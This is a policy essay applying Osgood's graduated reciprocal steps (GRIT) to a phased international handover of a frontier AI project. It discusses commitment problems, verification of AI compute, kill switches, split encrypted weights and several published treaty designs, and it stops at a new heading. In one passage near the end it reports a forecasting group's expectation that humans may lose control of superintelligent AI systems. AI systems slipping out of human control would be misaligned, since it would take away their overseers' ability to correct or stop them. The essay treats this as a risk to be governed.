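# Graduated reciprocal steps as a way to hand over a frontier AI project

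## The handover problem and Osgood's proposal for small reciprocal steps

In graduated reciprocal steps, parties that distrust each other take turns making small concessions, and make larger ones as the other side responds. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed a plan for such steps between 1959 and 1962 as a way out of the nuclear arms race, and called it GRIT. A similar idea has since appeared in writing on AI governance, where the problem is how a country with the most advanced AI project could share that project with other countries, including rivals, when they have good reason to doubt that it will do so.

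### The Leader's promise

Frontier AI projects build the most capable AI systems of their day. Suppose one state, the Leader, has a project that pulls clearly ahead of the rest. The Partners are the states that are to receive a share of control over the project, access to its systems or knowledge of how to build them. In a phased transfer, the Leader hands these over in scheduled stages. The Leader has a reason to promise such a transfer because the Partners can still help or hurt it. They can supply or withhold chips, run risky projects of their own, or try to steal the Leader's models.

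Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on international AI agreements, works through such a bargain between the United States and China. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development, Justen argues, ordinary benefits might not be enough. China could fear that the United States would break the deal and keep a powerful new technology to itself, leaving China with little in return for stopping. It might even prefer to attack American data centres first. Justen therefore separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. A veto over how the Leader develops and uses its best models would be power-sharing, whereas money is usually a benefit.

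China's worry in this example is a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A government may sincerely intend to keep its promise, but leaders cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path, as the political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis also saw a problem when a state grows so much stronger than its neighbours that it would lose little from a breakdown of cooperation, because it then leaves the others "few hostages for its good behavior". An AI Leader may drift into that position as its systems improve. It needs the Partners most at the start and is most tempted to drop them near the end, when the largest part of the promised share is due.

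A step is reversible if the giver can later withdraw the concession, as with metered access to a model that stays on the Leader's own computers. Sharing a training method or a usable copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) is irreversible, because the Partners will not unlearn the method and can run the model whatever the Leader later decides. Irreversible steps are the ones that settle the Partners' doubts, at least about the thing handed over, but a Leader unsure of its Partners will put them off longest.

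### Two games

Two simple games help show what small steps could and could not do here. In both, the Leader and the Partners each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Leader cooperates by delivering the share, and the Partners cooperate by keeping to whatever restraint they promised in return. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the tables list the Leader's ranking first.

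In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt as an example. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Assurance game | Partners cooperate | Partners defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Leader defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

A Leader does best by cooperating if it expects cooperation (1 rather than 2) and by defecting if it expects defection (3 rather than 4). All the parties have the same first choice, but mistrust alone can keep them from reaching it.

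In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partners cooperate | Partners defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Leader defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Only two numbers for each side have changed places, but reassurance no longer helps, because a Leader that is certain of its Partners' good faith still gains by cheating them. Jervis notes that defecting is the only rational response if the parties play only once. Cooperation becomes possible again if they expect to go on playing indefinitely, under conditions game theorists have worked out in detail.

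A commitment problem can turn the first table into the second. The Leader may well prefer a working partnership to a successful betrayal while it needs chips, restraint and goodwill from abroad, but it may prefer the betrayal once it no longer needs them.

Jervis lists what makes cooperation more likely in either game: larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses for a side that cooperates and gets cheated, smaller gains from cheating, larger losses from mutual defection, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Small steps most directly reduce the loss from being cheated. When that loss is low, Jervis points out, a state can wait to see what the other side does before choosing, and it need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. Splitting one large exchange into fifty small ones should have this effect. But the best case, for Jervis, is a state that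 loses little when others cheat it and a great deal when cooperation collapses. Smaller steps don't increase what a Leader that is far ahead would lose in a collapse.

### An arms race in reverse

Osgood, a professor of psychology and communications at the University of Illinois, came to the subject from the study of how people think under threat. He developed his plan in an article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), a paper, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and a book, *An alternative to war or surrender* (1962). The plan's full name varied over the years. In a late restatement, *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), Osgood called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction" and recalled noticing the acronym, GRIT, while doodling at a conference in the early sixties.

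Osgood started from the observation that arms races proceed without negotiation. One side builds weapons, the other responds with its own, and each response confirms the fears that prompted the building. In a talk that The Harvard Crimson reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood said that every move in the Cold War called forth both a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". Disarmament talks looked futile in that atmosphere, but how quickly each superpower copied the other gave Osgood some hope, since they could in principle copy peaceful moves as well as hostile ones.

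The 1983 article explains the psychology. People under strain sort the world into a good "we" and a bad "they", so the same act, such as stationing troops on a rival's border, seems acceptable when their own side does it and outrageous when the other side does. Osgood called this habit "psycho-logic". Anxiety makes it worse, because people under stress fall back on their most habitual responses just when they most need a new one. Immediate, concrete rewards or punishments, such as an arms contract, also move people more than remote ones, such as the possibility of a nuclear war.

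In deliberate escalation, on this account, one side initiates steps that gradually grow, push the opponent to respond in kind, and raise tension. Osgood proposed steps that work the same way but lower tension. Nation A takes small steps, well within its own limits of security, that invite similar steps from nation B. If B responds, both can accept more risk and A can take a somewhat larger step.

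Osgood's proposal falls far short of unilateral disarmament, though critics often confused the two. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, writing in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, shared the minority view that complete unilateral disarmament was less dangerous than the arms race, but did not think it practical in the near future. He made a more modest case for graduated steps, arguing that each carried a real but not crippling risk. In the foreword to the same issue, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, who sat on the president's science advisory committee, doubted that the Western allies could safely stop the arms race by acting alone.

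Whether the plan could work depends on how much of the conflict comes from fear. Fromm thought that mutual fear was the main cause of a possible war and that neither superpower had an overriding economic interest in conquest. If so, the two were in something like an assurance game without realizing it, and a plan that changed their expectations could get them out of it. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz doubted this in *Unilateral Initiatives*, an otherwise sympathetic 1965 essay. He argued that the Cold War was a matter of national interests and not of wills, that years of hostility had hardened into fixed national positions, and that unilateral initiatives might frighten people further, starting with the factory workers whose wages came from weapons. He saw little evidence that a highly rational policy could take hold in such an irrational setting.

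This objection is stronger for an AI handover than it was in 1965. Some of the Partners' fear would be the kind Osgood described, based on hostile images and worst-case guesses, and a series of kept promises might dissolve it. The rest would come from correctly seeing what the Leader could gain by reneging. Kept promises are weaker evidence against that danger, because a Leader who plans to renege later has good reason to keep the early promises.

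### The rules of GRIT

Osgood's 1983 list has ten rules. Most of them carry over to a phased transfer without much trouble, and the exceptions are instructive.

Osgood's plan first requires a state making initiatives to keep its ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation, and enough conventional strength to answer conventional aggression in proportion. He treated the deterrent as a base of security from which a state could take limited risks for peace. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021), which proposes reviving the plan for American and Russian arms control, notes that a 1980 version puts far more stress than the original on protecting the initiator from defection. Osgood never asked a superpower to give up its base of security, but a Leader that completes a transfer of control gives up part of its own. GRIT's rules therefore offer no guidance for the final stage of a handover.

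The steps are graduated, meaning that the risk in each one should depend on how the opponent responded to earlier ones. If the opponent reciprocates in good faith and on a fitting scale, the next step can be riskier. If not, the initiator continues with steps of about the same risk. In a handover, a Leader might first let foreign scientists query an older model, and move on to a newer model or looser monitoring only after the Partners had done something comparable.

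The initiator should also vary the field and location of its concessions. Spreading them over several areas avoids seriously weakening its position in any one and gives the opponent more ways to respond without feeling cornered. This suits AI fairly well, since a Leader can offer many different things, from model access and computing time to seats on the bodies that test its systems.

Osgood also argued that a state must switch completely from threats to conciliatory moves, because the two undermine each other, and that it must control its agencies tightly enough to prevent a hostile act during the campaign. A Leader would break this rule if it offered model access in the same month as it tightened export controls on chips.

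The government must publicly announce each initiative some time before it acts and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, because an unexplained concession may look like weakness or a trick. For the same reason, the series should not open with a large, sudden move, which an opponent could take for a loss of nerve and answer with more aggression. The 1962 book also included a rule that is missing from the later list. Under this rule, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the opponent should be unable to predict the field, place and time of an initiative before the announcement. A phased transfer on a published timetable gives up that unpredictability.

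The announcement comes with an invitation to respond in some form. Osgood worded this invitation carefully, because specifying exactly what the opponent must do turns it into a demand, which carries an implied threat. Any response with the same intent is enough. The psychological reasoning is that making a voluntary concession does more to change an opponent's attitude than anything the initiator can do. Horowitz was stricter, and counted an initiative as genuine only if the initiator did not demand a matching act before or after it.

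Once the government has announced a step, it must carry it out on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. It has already calculated the risk by then, and if it delayed, it would lose the credibility that the announcement was meant to win. It must also keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding on a nail, and admitted that it angered most military men.

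Finally, each step should be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. Osgood advised states to start with acts whose meaning is obvious, while the risks are small, and expected suspicion of inspection to fade as the exchange went on. In 1961, for example, he suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that the Soviet Union could see that no first strike was coming. This order is awkward with AI because partners can easily tell that they have access to a model, but less easily whether it is the Leader's best model or whether a better one is in training.

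### Against tit-for-tat and the negotiated schedule

Writers on cooperation often mention GRIT together with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Both open with a friendly move and reward a friendly reply. They differ in the situation they start from and in how they respond to a refusal.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the start of a game, but rivals are usually already in the middle of one. If two states are defecting and each copies the other's last move, they will keep defecting forever. Osgood's plan is a way to break this cycle. One side publicly announces that it will stop copying the other, then makes a cooperative move.

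Suppose the Leader opens with a month of metered access for the Partners' scientists, and the Partners do nothing. A Leader playing tit-for-tat withholds its next concession until the Partners move. A Leader following GRIT announces another step of about the same size, perhaps in a different field, and takes it on the promised day. This patience is useful because suspicious governments may need several signals before they believe one, and a missed reply can be an accident or a result of slow politics. But unanswered steps that the Leader cannot reverse add up, so Osgood's claim that the risk stays roughly constant throughout is true only of each step taken singly. Ten small disclosures about training methods may give away as much as one large one, and Partners who understand the rules could collect them without giving anything back.

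The opposite danger arises when the exchange goes well. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that nothing in GRIT itself ensures that parties who behaved well over small matters will do so over larger ones, where they have more to gain by opportunism. Because the steps grow as each side reciprocates, success increases what each side could gain by betrayal. Tit-for-tat doesn't solve this problem either, because it punishes a betrayal on the next move, which is of little use if the betrayal has already ended the game.

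A negotiated schedule differs from both because the parties commit to every stage in advance. In the START I treaty of 1991, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on phased cuts in nuclear arms before they began making them. Once such a treaty enters into force, both parties are bound to every stage, and a state that misses one is in breach. Under GRIT, the initiator commits only itself, and only to the step it has just announced. The other side has no obligations at any point. Osgood wrote in the 1962 book, in a passage reprinted by Clinton St. Quarterly, that GRIT is "more like courtship than marriage", with each player watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

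The looseness of voluntary steps is an advantage at the beginning, when neither government could get a treaty past its own sceptics. Osgood thought initiatives might supply the momentum that negotiations lacked. At the end of a handover the looseness is more of a liability, because partners who are to shut down their own AI projects for good will want to know what they are owed and by what date, and they can't learn that from a series of voluntary gestures.

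### Reversible steps for AI

*Sharing the AI Windfall* contains a version of the idea for AI. Justen does not mention Osgood or GRIT, and arrives at phased steps by asking how the United States could make its promises believable. The post lists several tools: a record of kept commitments, international inspection, mutual evaluation, ratified treaties, penalties agreed in advance (including valuables that a defector would forfeit from escrow), and "phased implementation with reversible steps". Each side would take small steps that it could undo, building trust before making larger commitments. Justen thinks this is especially important where mistrust is deep.

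In the example, China agrees to pause some of its frontier AI work. At first it would halt its programme without fully dismantling it, so it could start again if the United States broke the agreement.

The process Justen describes is closer to a negotiated schedule than to GRIT, since the two governments would agree on the phases before either moved. Small steps also serve a different purpose. In Osgood's plan they keep the initiator safe while changing the other side's mind, whereas in the China example they can be reversed, which protects the weaker party by leaving it something to fall back on. That protection weakens over time, because a programme that has stood still for two years while the Leader's moved on is a poorer fallback than one that stopped last month, even if it still has every chip and engineer.

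The Leader will find it easiest to make concessions it can reverse, but these do the least to reassure the Partners. Justen points out that if the United States shared a model through an online interface and kept the weights, it could cut off access at any time. That makes the offer safer to give, but Justen also notes that a benefit the giver can revoke requires more trust from the receiver. A series made up only of such concessions could run smoothly for years without reducing the commitment problem. Osgood's favourite real-world case, the exchange of gestures between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963, has the same limitation. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, neither side yielded anything that would "foreclose future options".

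Justen acknowledges that the tools may stop working once AI is very advanced. Such AI could give the leading country new weapons, enormous wealth or even protection against nuclear attack, and so let it break nearly any commitment with few consequences. Other states could refuse deals they would otherwise want just because they believe this is coming, even if they are wrong. A defence against nuclear attack would also remove the mutual deterrent that GRIT's first rule depends on. Justen calls keeping promises credible under these conditions a formidable task and leaves it for other work.

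No government has yet handed over a frontier AI project, in stages or otherwise, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from formal models, laboratory games, Cold War diplomacy and arms treaties. A little comes from the recent conduct of AI companies and governments. For the proposal to work, a series of small reciprocal concessions must build enough trust for the Leader to make a transfer it cannot undo, and must do so while the Leader still needs the Partners. Evidence that small concessions tend to bring small concessions in return is not enough to show that this can happen.

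## What an AI project could share, how it is checked, and what can be taken back

What an AI project can share ranges from news of its own accidents, the smallest step, to a usable copy of its model weights, the largest. The United States and China have begun to discuss the smallest step. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to continue talks on AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The table lists these two steps and seven between them, roughly in order of how much the Leader commits.

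| Step | What the Partners gain | How they check delivery | Can the Leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Early warning of accidents and misuse | Poorly: they can only compare reports with leaks and their own intelligence | Yes, by ceasing to report |
| Evaluation results | A picture of what the Leader's models can do | They rerun the tests, if they can confirm which model they are testing | Yes for future results, no for past ones |
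| Resident inspectors | A view of chips, staff and training runs | Inspectors see for themselves, at the sites they know about | Yes, by expelling them, which everyone would notice |
| Metered model access | Use of the model for science, industry or defence | They use it, but can't easily tell whether it is the best one | Yes, within minutes |
| Inference compute (chips for running finished models) | Use of models on a large scale | They run jobs and measure the speed | Yes, within minutes |
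| Votes on training and deployment | A say in what the project does, perhaps a veto | They see the vote, but need other means to see whether the Leader obeys it | Yes, by leaving the agreement or ignoring the result |
| Data centres on Partners' soil | Physical hold over some of the chips | They count the chips and run them | Partly: the Leader can cut off models and new chips, but can't fetch the building |
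| Algorithms and training methods | The ability to build similar models | They train a model and see if it works, but can't tell what the Leader left out | No |
| Model weights | The ability to run the model independently | They load the copy and test it | No, though the copy ages |

The order is only rough. Some governments would rather give foreigners an account on an older model than let an inspector live next to the data centre, and a real veto over training could be a bigger sacrifice for the Leader than a few buildings abroad.

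Partners can check a working service or a physical object more easily than a promise that the Leader will tell them everything of a certain kind. An empty incident log could mean that nothing went wrong or that something did and the Leader didn't report it, and a training method may still produce a decent model if the Leader withholds one trick. Similarly, a veto over training runs is worth little if the Partners wouldn't notice a run that the Leader never put to a vote.

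### Why some steps are permanent

Model access, computing time and votes last only while the Leader keeps supplying the service or respecting the result. The Leader may lose its reputation or its supply of foreign chips if it takes any of these back, but nothing physically prevents it from doing so.

Sharing knowledge or weights means copying them. The Leader could demand that the Partners delete the weights file, but it could never be sure that they had. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, lists "proof-of-secure-erasure" among the supporting technologies for checking an AI agreement. Such a proof can show that a particular device no longer holds the file, but it can't rule out an earlier copy stored elsewhere.

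Building data centres abroad is partly reversible. The host could seize the building, but chips fail and go out of date, and a Leader that controls the supply of new ones can reduce the site's capacity over a few years by withholding replacements. Even the reversible steps can't be fully undone, because inspectors remember what they saw, and a Partner with enough metered access can use the model's answers to train an imitation.

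Even so, there is a large jump between hosting data centres and receiving algorithms or weights. The Leader can undo most of what it has given before that jump, though with some loss, but afterwards it can only stop giving more. Algorithms can be handed over in smaller steps, since the Leader can disclose one method at a time. Weights are harder to divide than warheads, which a treaty can remove a hundred at a time, because half of a model's weights are useless until the other half arrives. The Leader could instead hand over the weights of a model that it has already replaced. That would make the step smaller, but Partners with a two-year-old model have less to fall back on if the Leader breaks off. The final step therefore tends to stay large, which makes it hard to enforce.

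### Three approaches to verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, treats the three as complementary, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Amodo gives examples of such claims: that the model running on certain computers has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. In a handover, the Partners would also want to know that the Leader has no better model hidden elsewhere, which inspecting a single site cannot establish.

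Oversight relies on people with access to sites, records and staff, and it is the approach closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that physical inspections could begin immediately, with international inspectors counting chips and setting up cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. It also considers chips that report their own location remotely, which would require fewer visits but more technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues, whom the same review cites, describe a top level of assurance that combines short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring meant to catch active deception. They judge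 this level not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but a Partner that suspects the Leader of planning to renege would want something close to it.

Proof-based verification uses cryptography to let one side check a result without seeing the data behind it. As Lawfare explains the general technique, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other party the result, with a proof that the right program ran on the right data. A Leader could in principle prove that its model had passed an agreed safety test while keeping the weights secret. This approach requires the least trust but is the least mature for models of frontier size. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design, treats zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true) as a "tentative plan B", for use if and when they mature.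 A proof also covers only the computation that somebody chose to prove, so it does not show what else the Leader's chips were doing.

Infrastructure-based verification is meant to cover that gap by building the checks into the data centre. In the design just mentioned, taps on the network cables record the traffic between machines, and the operator commits to those records before anyone knows which will be examined. Checkers then examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection, so that secrets don't leak. The evidence can tie each use of a model to a particular piece of hardware and time. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, describes a related scheme with special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for the private computations.

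Both governments would have to trust the recording equipment, which is a problem when one of them may have made the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to record all traffic in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This field is moving quickly, but most of the work is still at the research stage. The fingerprinting paper treats the problem of undeclared computers as "fully outside of the scope". For those, the Partners must rely on sales records, power use, satellites, informers and spies.

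Some places may stay closed to inspectors however good the equipment becomes. The Oxford Martin report predicts severe political difficulty in regulating the AI inside weapons and other mobile devices in sensitive fields. A Leader is likely to open its commercial data centres long before its military ones, where the Partners would most fear a hidden model.

### Sharing one project among allies

Two published designs would create a shared AI project under American leadership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and private companies, built up in five phases:

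1. The governments agree on a pilot project, commit money and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster, train one frontier model on it with strict safety tests, and give the participants access.
3. If the pilot goes well, they buy the next generation of chips and train the next model, a decision that would recur every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national frontier projects fold into the partnership, because chip makers sell it their best chips first, or sell them to nobody else.
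5. The partnership reaches monitoring agreements with adversaries, which stay outside it.

Belfield models the project's gradual growth on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built ever larger accelerators and decided on each one separately. The participants can "experiment without having to commit fully", gaining confidence as they go. This is close to a phased transfer, but most of the steps are investments. The clusters would be in the United States, and Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions while the allies are notified and consulted. If the allies dislike the result, they can complain or leave. Their threat to leave is serious while the project depends on chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, and they can repeat it each time a new cluster is proposed. The threat would be weaker against a Leader that needed no more clusters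 from them.

Belfield places the handover itself in the pilot phase and offers two ways to distribute the trained model. Users could reach it through a central interface, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The licensed bodies would need similar monitoring to stop anyone from copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into them. But a power station uses up its uranium and needs more, whereas a licensed body can run the weights for as long as it has chips. A monitoring failure would therefore be more serious than at a power station, because the project would lose control of the model rather than some fuel.

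Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts more of the control in writing. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. Forethought, a research group, models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began under American dominance. The group presents the design as a work in progress with details that are almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, joined by the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their role in the chip supply chain. China could join later as an ordinary member.

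Members vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52% and the other founders together hold 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, including outsiders that agree not to train frontier models of their own, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values and instructions it follows, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

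The founders' consent is the stronger of these two checks. Companies may buy some of the last 23% but get no vote with it. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points, slightly more than two-thirds. It would still need the consent of five other founders, and any four could block it.

Forethought adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. "If technically feasible", the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to each founder, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

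The design gives the Partners their rights at the start, before the project has anything decisive to withhold, rather than through a long series of concessions. This is its main attraction as an answer to the commitment problem. Its weakness is that the draft treaty is only an interim arrangement. The members would settle the permanent one up to five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner, so the Partners could be negotiating the lasting terms with a Leader that already has what it wanted from them.

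### Slowing down together

Two other designs include China from the beginning and focus more on limiting AI than on sharing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop development of AI much smarter than people until it could go ahead safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. An appendix sketches a five-stage path to the treaty, but they call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it as such.

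In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start exchanging limited information about chips. In the second, the two countries set up secure channels between officials, announce large training runs in advance, and make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems. The disclosures cover each system's purpose, capabilities, location and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. In the third stage, the countries negotiate a treaty with binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are being used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for using the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

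Like Osgood's plan, the early stages use modest, fairly safe moves to prepare for larger ones. But the treaty that follows prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit several models had already exceeded when Scher and colleagues wrote, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also forbids any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Moving from yearly reports to these limits is as large a jump as moving from sharing access to a model to sharing its weights, and the outline doesn't explain what would persuade either government to make it.

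Partners would learn a great deal under this treaty but would not receive the Leader's technology, and they could access models they didn't train only with the owner's permission. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers. Either country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Inspectors could enter within 24 hours of approval, and any one country could be inspected this way up to 20 times a year. But approval requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. To partly make up for this, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives both countries all the information the treaty body collects and protects each country's own intelligence gathering.

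A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, transfer its large chip clusters to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could react if an outsider suddenly caught up. A long notice period reassures the members who stay but makes a nervous government less willing to sign.

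*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes furthest in giving technology away. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's data centres remain vulnerable to the other.

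*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They then trace the existing chips, of which the planners expect to find 98.5%, and move them to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Both countries then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Other countries get some data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no real vote.

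This design reaches an irreversible step sooner than any of the others, because published research cannot be taken back, even if the deal fails a year later. *total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan. It describes a crude stopgap deal made in a hurry and a sturdier regime built up from it, so inspection, at least, would be introduced in stages.

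*Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons to expect the deal to decline. Arms control agreements tend to lapse after some years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could train a dangerous military AI, though the planners calculate that it would take more than a decade to give the cheater a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university laboratory's equipment will be enough for a dangerous system, and inspectors will no longer be able to find the relevant sites. The post concludes that the countries have a decade or two to get what they want out of the deal. A phased transfer would face the same limit, so its steps can't be so small and slow that the checks stop working before it is finished.

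A collapse could also leave the world worse off than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous than the one the deal had prevented. How much worse the outcome would be depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. A faster race could add little to a 99% risk of extinction, but it could add a great deal to a 10% risk. The remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, since a side gains little by starting a race if it expects to lose its data centres as a result.

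### Would Washington accept it?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the bargain. The plan offers China access to American algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms give Beijing good reasons to sign, but Friedman argues that they are also the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would fail with Beijing, because it would look more like containment than arms control. Better inspection can't fix this, since the two governments disagree about who should be ahead.

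The AI Futures Project's closest answer is that the lead is worth less than Washington thinks. It does not expect the winner of the race to be far ahead or to slow down alone for safety. If the race continues, it does not expect people to keep control of their AI systems as these become superintelligent. On that view, the United States would be giving up a short lead in a race that would probably end with it losing control of its own AI systems. *Introducing Plan A* adds that the slower plan would bring cures for disease and very fast growth within a decade, with plenty for everyone to share.

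An American president who accepted all of this would have good reason to sign. But the AI Futures Project also warns that, if the machines did stay obedient, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months" and have options that amount to taking over the world. A few months' lead may then be worth a great deal, at least to a government that trusts its engineers, and Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The scenario also doesn't show how Washington comes to agree. *Introducing Plan A* says the planners tried hard to make China's behaviour believable but made America wise "by narrative fiat". The objection is therefore still open, and it applies to any handover whose first large step is irreversible.

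### Devices that replace trust

Finke separates two kinds of agreement. In an ordinary treaty, a state that breaks its word risks sanctions and a damaged reputation. In the second kind, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt the work by withholding its key. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are of the second kind. So are several options that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Plan A's vulnerable data centres serve the same purpose, but rely on missiles or sabotage instead of keys.

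These devices make betrayal less rewarding, but they do little to show whether the Leader would keep its word without them. A Leader that can't unlock the weights alone will behave in much the same way whether or not it is honest, so after ten years without a betrayal, the Partners have learned mostly that the locks worked. Incident reports, inspections and access delivered on time can build trust because the Leader could have lied or delayed and did not. Osgood's plan relied on voluntary acts for this reason.

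Replacing trust may be the better choice at the end of a handover, because a good record counts for least then. Split keys also partly fill the gap between sharing access and sharing weights. A Partner that holds one part of the encrypted file can't run the model, but together with others it can stop the Leader from running it, all before the Leader has given anyone a working copy.

They still leave several things to take on trust. A model must be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the building where that happens may be able to copy it. The Leader could have kept a copy from before the split, and could run it on the half of the computing power that is on its own soil. The rules for keys and for votes can also conflict. Under Forethought's wording, six founders other than the United States could together unlock the weights, although the voting rules would forbid them to release any without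 American consent.

A kill switch is also poorly suited to small violations. If the only penalty is to destroy the other side's data centres, nobody will use it over a late report or a barred inspector, and such violations may pile up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains in detail how to make computing power visible but includes no procedure for reaching decisions.

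The Leader must also agree to install these controls while it could still refuse. That moves the commitment problem to an earlier date, when the Leader needs its Partners more and has less to lose by limiting its own options. Small steps could help then. For example, the Leader could fit the switches and split keys to one cluster that runs an older model, and let the Partners shut it down once to confirm that they can.

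## Game theory of trading in small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for dividing a large promise into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither pays, because whoever goes first may find that the other doesn't follow. If they instead take turns making many small payments, each can test the other while risking only one payment. Dividing the promise also gives two strangers something like a lasting relationship, in which someone who cheats stands to lose the other's future payments.

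The strength of this argument depends on how much each side still has to gain at every step, which game theorists can calculate. The calculations are simplest if relative power stays fixed, so that a side that has just received something is no harder to punish than before. Relative power may shift during an AI handover, but a plan that fails even with fixed power is unlikely to work when the Leader is becoming relatively more powerful.

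### How much future cooperation needs

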